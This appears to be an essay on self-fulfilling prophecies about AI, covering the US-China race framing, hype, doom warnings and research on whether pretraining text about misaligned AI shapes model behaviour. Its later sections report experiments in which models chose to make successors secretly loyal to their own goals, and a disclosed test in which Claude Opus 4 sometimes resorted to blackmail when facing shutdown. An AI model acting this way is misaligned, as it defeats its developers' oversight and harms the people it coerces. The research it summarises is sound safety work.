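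On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports his speech and presents the exchange as cooperation on shared risks between countries that will go on competing. Less than a week later, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

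Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua reported Xi as saying, more broadly, that AI must always remain under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

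None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. The incident channel could keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and the exchange of testing methods could make each less afraid that the other is careless. The talks are also evidence against the claim that the rivals cannot coordinate. No one knows whether either would slow down if the other did, and Bessent was still saying in November that American companies had to keep their lead.

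### Is the belief false to begin with?

There is good evidence that the rivalry is real whatever anyone calls it. CNAS points out that as early as 2017, China set itself the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That same year, Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". The United States and China also have conflicting military and economic interests that do not depend on the race metaphor. If "race" means only that they are competing, the belief was true from the start and does not meet Merton's first condition.

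But the word "race" usually implies two further claims. One is that the rival would exploit any restraint. A government that acts on this claim never holds back long enough to find out whether it is true. The other is that falling behind means losing, which depends on what AI turns out to be capable of. The critics have a stronger case against these claims, though it gives reason to doubt them and does not prove either false.

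The way people talk about a real rivalry can also intensify it. The sociologist Edemilson Paraná makes this argument in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. He accepts that the technological rivalry is real but argues that if each side assumes any restraint will let the other move ahead, acceleration seems rational to both. American restrictions encourage Chinese self-reliance, and Washington then sees Chinese advances as a reason for more restrictions. This is the most plausible version of the critics' argument, because talk of a race is only a contributing cause in it, much as the expectation of war was for Merton.

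It is much harder to say how much the belief in an AI race has contributed to the race itself. In classrooms, researchers could separate the accurate part of teachers' expectations from the self-fulfilling part by comparing many pupils. The rivalry between the United States and China is a single case, and researchers have no similar pair of superpowers unexposed to the idea of a race to compare it with.

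The belief that AI will be decisive could also do great harm without coming true. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI development, in which countries that were behind often started a conflict to prevent a rival from locking in its dominance. These conflicts ruined games in which the safety work had gone well. The game's organisers worry that a real state might attack for the same reason if it merely believed that a rival's AI was decisive. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it had little time left to act. Players risk nothing by starting a war, so these sessions are better evidence of how an attack could come about than of how likely it is.

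One small experiment has tested whether crisis stories change what people expect. A researcher asked 42 people from an online community's Telegram channel to estimate the chances of four kinds of US-China cooperation over the next hundred years. About half first read a scenario that cast them as the US president. In the scenario, China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, China was about to give the AI control of its military, and the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike.

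Those who read the scenario expected more cooperation than the other group did. They put the chance of a mutual pause in AI development at 19 per cent, against 13 per cent in the other group, and the chance of an agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons at 48 per cent, against 39. They also gave higher estimates for mutual inspections of laboratories and for a joint international project. A combined test gave a p-value of 0.04, which is weak evidence from such a small group. Of those who read the scenario, 38 per cent, or about eight people, authorised the strike.

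The result suggests that a frightening story can make cooperation seem more likely, at least to people who already follow the subject. The study did not test the race story, because the scenario described an emergency and participants gave forecasts instead of choosing between restraint and racing. In a more direct experiment, researchers would tell some people that their rival is racing and others that it is cautious, then have both groups play the stag hunt for money.

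## AI hype and predictions of doom, 2023 to 2026

AI hype means claims about AI that go beyond the evidence at the time. Such claims can still come true, sometimes because people believed them. For example, a company might say its systems will soon do a programmer's job. Investors who believe this pay for chips and researchers, and talented graduates choose the field because they expect it to matter. The company can then train larger models and run more experiments, and a few years later it may have built roughly what it promised.

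Belief could decide whether an AI system gets built. Suppose a new system would cost $10 billion to develop, and 20 investors have $1 billion each. Each will invest only if she expects at least nine others to do so. A forecast that the system will exist in five years will then come true if the investors believe it and fail if they doubt it, like a bank run in reverse. The facts still limit what belief can do, as they did for the bank. If the system depends on a discovery nobody knows how to make, the investors could spend all $20 billion without building it.

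*AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) recounts that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other American computer scientists introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 to present a research programme and raise funds for it. No usable breakthroughs followed in the 1960s or 1970s. In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus complained of reading every day that computers could play chess, translate languages and recognise patterns, and would soon take people's jobs. Computers now do the first three very well, but this took decades and required far faster chips. Manufacturers developed those chips mostly for other purposes, so the early hype was at most a distant contributing cause of this progress.

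A more recent example is only a guess. A contributor to the forum thread *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* thinks that Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", the essay that argued for racing, "probably caused Project Stargate to some extent". OpenAI and its partners launched Stargate, a data-centre venture, at the White House in January 2025. The contributor reasons that the essay got Republicans to take AI seriously, which is plausible but hard to check.

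Investors also look at what existing models can do and what customers pay for them. Expectations based on such evidence are accurate forecasts rather than self-fulfilling prophecies, just as most of what teachers expect of pupils is accurate. It is hard to tell how much of the investment is based on evidence and how much on hype.

### Claims that stay false

Hype can also change what people do without making its claims true. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple chat program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' words into questions. Rehak writes that Weizenbaum was astonished when people credited it with empathy and a personality. The program continued to rearrange users' sentences regardless of how they treated it.

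Rehak also cites a 2022 German report on AI in public administration, which found that officials often called projects AI-based when the software was conventional. Calling a booking system AI may help it win approval, but doesn't change how it works. Predictive policing did more damage. Its supporters assumed that software could forecast where crimes would happen, much as seismologists try to forecast earthquakes. In some cases fewer than one prediction in a hundred was accurate, and some programs disproportionately flagged Black neighbourhoods.

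Jobs can also disappear because of a false claim. If a company dismisses 50 clerks because it expects software to replace them, they are out of work even if the software can't do their jobs, and dismissing them does not improve the software. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that the public's reaction to a round of layoffs depends more on whom people hold responsible than on whether AI really caused it. A frightening story about AI wrecking the economy might lower share prices for a week, but that fall would not be the economic collapse the story describes.

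### Warnings that recruit builders

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that a prominent forecaster of AI catastrophe encouraged people to build advanced AI rather than putting them off. On 3 February 2023 he posted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything a human mind can. In the post, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, Altman said that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, helped the London company DeepMind to get funded and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

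Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and has warned for about 20 years that advanced AI would kill everyone. A New York Times profile, reprinted by DT Next as *DoomsdAI*, supports part of Altman's account. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. The reporter also says that employees of top AI companies routinely tell him Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career.

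It is less clear that the predictions of doom attracted them. Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast for the singularity, the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. He at first wanted to speed it up, according to a summary of Hagey (2025) in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*. A reader could have learned from him that AGI was possible and enormously important without accepting his warning. Smoking Robot also reads Altman's post as partly retaliation for Yudkowsky's public criticism of him.

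The warnings would not quite be self-fulfilling even if they did recruit builders. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, makes a conditional claim in its title. If the claim is true, persuading people to build the AI would be disastrous, but the claim would not have been false at first, as Merton requires. If it is false, people can build the AI and survive. Only an unconditional forecast that AI will kill everyone could come true because the warnings attracted builders.

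The risk of catastrophe is the chance that people build a dangerous kind of AI multiplied by the chance that it goes wrong if they do. Suppose, with invented figures, that these chances are 50 per cent and 20 per cent without any warnings, so the risk is 10 per cent. Warnings then attract enough builders to raise the chance of building it to 80 per cent. If the warnings also make builders careful enough to cut the chance of it going wrong to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 8 per cent. If they cut that chance only to 15 per cent, the risk rises to 12 per cent. Altman's post is evidence only about the chance that people build it.

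### Warnings that defeat themselves

Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective international treaty to shut AI down. He hopes for a self-defeating prophecy, one that fails because people act on it.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks many forecasters have overlooked this possibility. His August 2026 paper concerns scenarios in which people lose control of AI slowly. In one, by Kulveit and colleagues, AI becomes better than human experts in more and more fields. Companies stop needing workers, AI-made material takes over culture, and governments come to depend on AI more than on their citizens, until institutions no longer serve human interests. In another, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses.

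He objects that each step in these scenarios makes the next more likely and almost nothing counteracts this. He cites the Thomas theorem: people will respond to what they believe AI is doing to them, as well as to what it actually does. Some will see AI as a threat to their livelihoods or freedom and organise against it. Some already have, through hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage training data and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in which the writers demanded rules on the use of AI. Other people will depend on AI for income or companionship and may defend it.

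Jedlička calls a large enough reaction a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by people expecting the technological singularity, possibly well before any machine reaches it. If the reaction stops or redirects the technology, the prediction can turn out false because people believed it.

Jedlička is right that a forecast of human behaviour should allow for people reading the forecast, but his historical examples do not show that resistance works. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioting farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička himself says the direct impact of such episodes was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt and assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it. Jedlička accepts that governments might suppress resistance, that warnings might go unheeded and that AI might attempt a takeover whatever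 the public thinks. His argument gives reason to expect more disruption than the gradual scenarios describe, but he does not show how likely a better outcome is.

He also treats the Thomas theorem and the self-fulfilling prophecy as nearly the same idea and uses a bank run as the example of both. His argument depends only on the theorem. Workers who wrongly believe that AI is about to replace them may strike, and the strike is a real consequence even if the belief never comes true.

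### Forecasts as training text

Doom predictions may also influence AI models directly. Developers first train a language model to predict a very large body of text, which includes novels about murderous computers and technical papers on how AI might deceive its makers. In March 2025 Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, suggested that this text could teach models to behave as it describes. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), he proposed measuring the effect and, if it was real, changing the training data. He described the idea as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

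Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a small language model, with 6.9 billion adjustable parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One version learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from text with most material about AI removed, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations for one version and behaving well for the other.

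The researchers then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two possible answers. In one, based on the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The artificial documents had covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the dilemmas, but the researchers had deliberately written none for the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, meaning those that served the AI's own aims against its developers' intentions.

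| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with AI material filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations they had not covered. The documents about misbehaving AI had a small effect that did not carry over. Picking answers at random would score 50 per cent, so the model with 51 per cent had, on average, no preference either way.

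The filtered model is better evidence for Turner's suspicion because it shows the effect of ordinary writing about AI. Without that writing, misaligned choices fell from 45 to 31 per cent. But the filter removed robot stories, news and general discussion along with the warnings, so the difference cannot be attributed to doom predictions alone.

After pretraining and before release, developers train a model further on examples of how they want it to behave, a stage called post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training and found that the benefit of the good examples lasted. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made misaligned choices 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on examples of well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour now did better than the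 ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But the harm lasted in some further versions, in which they added the bad examples near the end of pretraining.

These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers could afford only one training run of each version. Larger models acting on their own might respond differently. OpenAI has reported an experiment in which a later stage of training, reinforcement learning, quickly erased what a model had learned from documents about aligned AI. The benefit also did not carry over to tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI's researchers pointed out that lessons about misaligned AI fade too.

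Anthropic has tried similar methods on Claude, its own model. In 2025 it disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test where it faced shutdown. A year later, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company traced this mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. In "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), Anthropic reported that training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people about ethical dilemmas cut such behaviour to zero in its tests. Training on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, also helped. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

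Good stories could improve a model's conduct whatever had made it bad, so the success of the remedy does not prove the diagnosis. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) have more direct evidence that descriptions matter. They trained two models on documents about different sets of intended values, then gave both identical training in good behaviour, and the models ended up with different values.

The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since October 2025 had scored zero, a perfect score, on the test that includes blackmail. This result does not show how the models would behave in very different situations.

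### Does a model define its situation?

Learning from text has much the same result as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the process is different. W. I. Thomas's definition of the situation came from deliberation between a stimulus and an act, a stage that pretraining lacks. A program adjusts the model's parameters so that the model predicts the next word slightly better, and after enough stories about scheming computers, the model becomes more likely to write scheming when the character is a computer.

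The stories can affect a model even if nobody believes them. Tice and colleagues' training documents included science fiction and film plots as well as imitation news reports and research papers. A depositor, by contrast, doesn't withdraw her money because she read a novel about a bank run. In this respect, pretraining is closer to what Thomas wrote about children, who absorb their family's definitions long before they can examine them.

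The resemblance is stronger once the model is in use. Tice and colleagues told their models, "You are an AI assistant." If a model behaves badly because its training text linked that description with bad behaviour, the description is acting as something like a definition of the situation. Turner suspects that this matters less than a simpler effect, in which training on text about deceit strengthens whatever inside the model produces deceit.

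Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a model the same dilemmas twice, with a prompt describing it first as an AI and then as a human employee. If the extra documents about AI changed its choices only under the AI prompt, the effect would depend on what the model represents itself as being. An equal change under both prompts would mean the model had only acquired a habit.

### Would it be better to say less?

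Some industry leaders think that talk of doom is itself harmful. In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, a headline described the investor Marc Andreessen as "furious at the AI ‘doomer’ movement" (Lichtenberg 2023, *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the complaint in nearly Mertonian terms in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief".

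Amodei takes risks from AI seriously but objects to fatalism, which could be self-fulfilling if enough people gave up on making AI safe. Yudkowsky sounded like a fatalist in 2022, when he announced, in what some took for an April Fools' joke, that his institute would turn to helping people accept their fate. By 2025 he was promoting a book and asking for a treaty, so at least in his case, being nearly certain of disaster did not lead to giving up.

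The complaint about training text would apply to any warning, however hopeful. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed with the hypothesis in Turner's post but asked for a disclaimer, because he expected people to use the hypothesis as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who discussed the danger. Turner first replied that whether people should have produced such text was an empirical question. He then added a notice headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations", which said that self-censorship would make little difference among trillions of other tokens.

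Martin Randall, another commenter on Turner's post, argued that silence would help only in the odd case where all human writing is safe to train on except writing about misaligned AI. If other writing can also produce dangerous models, people need to discuss the danger to avoid it. Even in the odd case, he said, it has been too late for silence since *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968.

Silence also would not remove dangers that do not come from text, just as depositors' confidence cannot rescue a bank whose borrowers have gone broke. Yudkowsky gave a similar answer when the New York Times asked whether his followers might turn to violence. He said that refusing to discuss a threat to all life because someone might misuse the words "would be a foolish way for humanity to go extinct".

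Tice and colleagues found that adding examples of AI behaving well worked much better than filtering out talk of AI, so developers have a better option than avoiding the subject. Many of the examples discussed the danger openly, often by describing an AI that considered a misaligned action and then decided against it.
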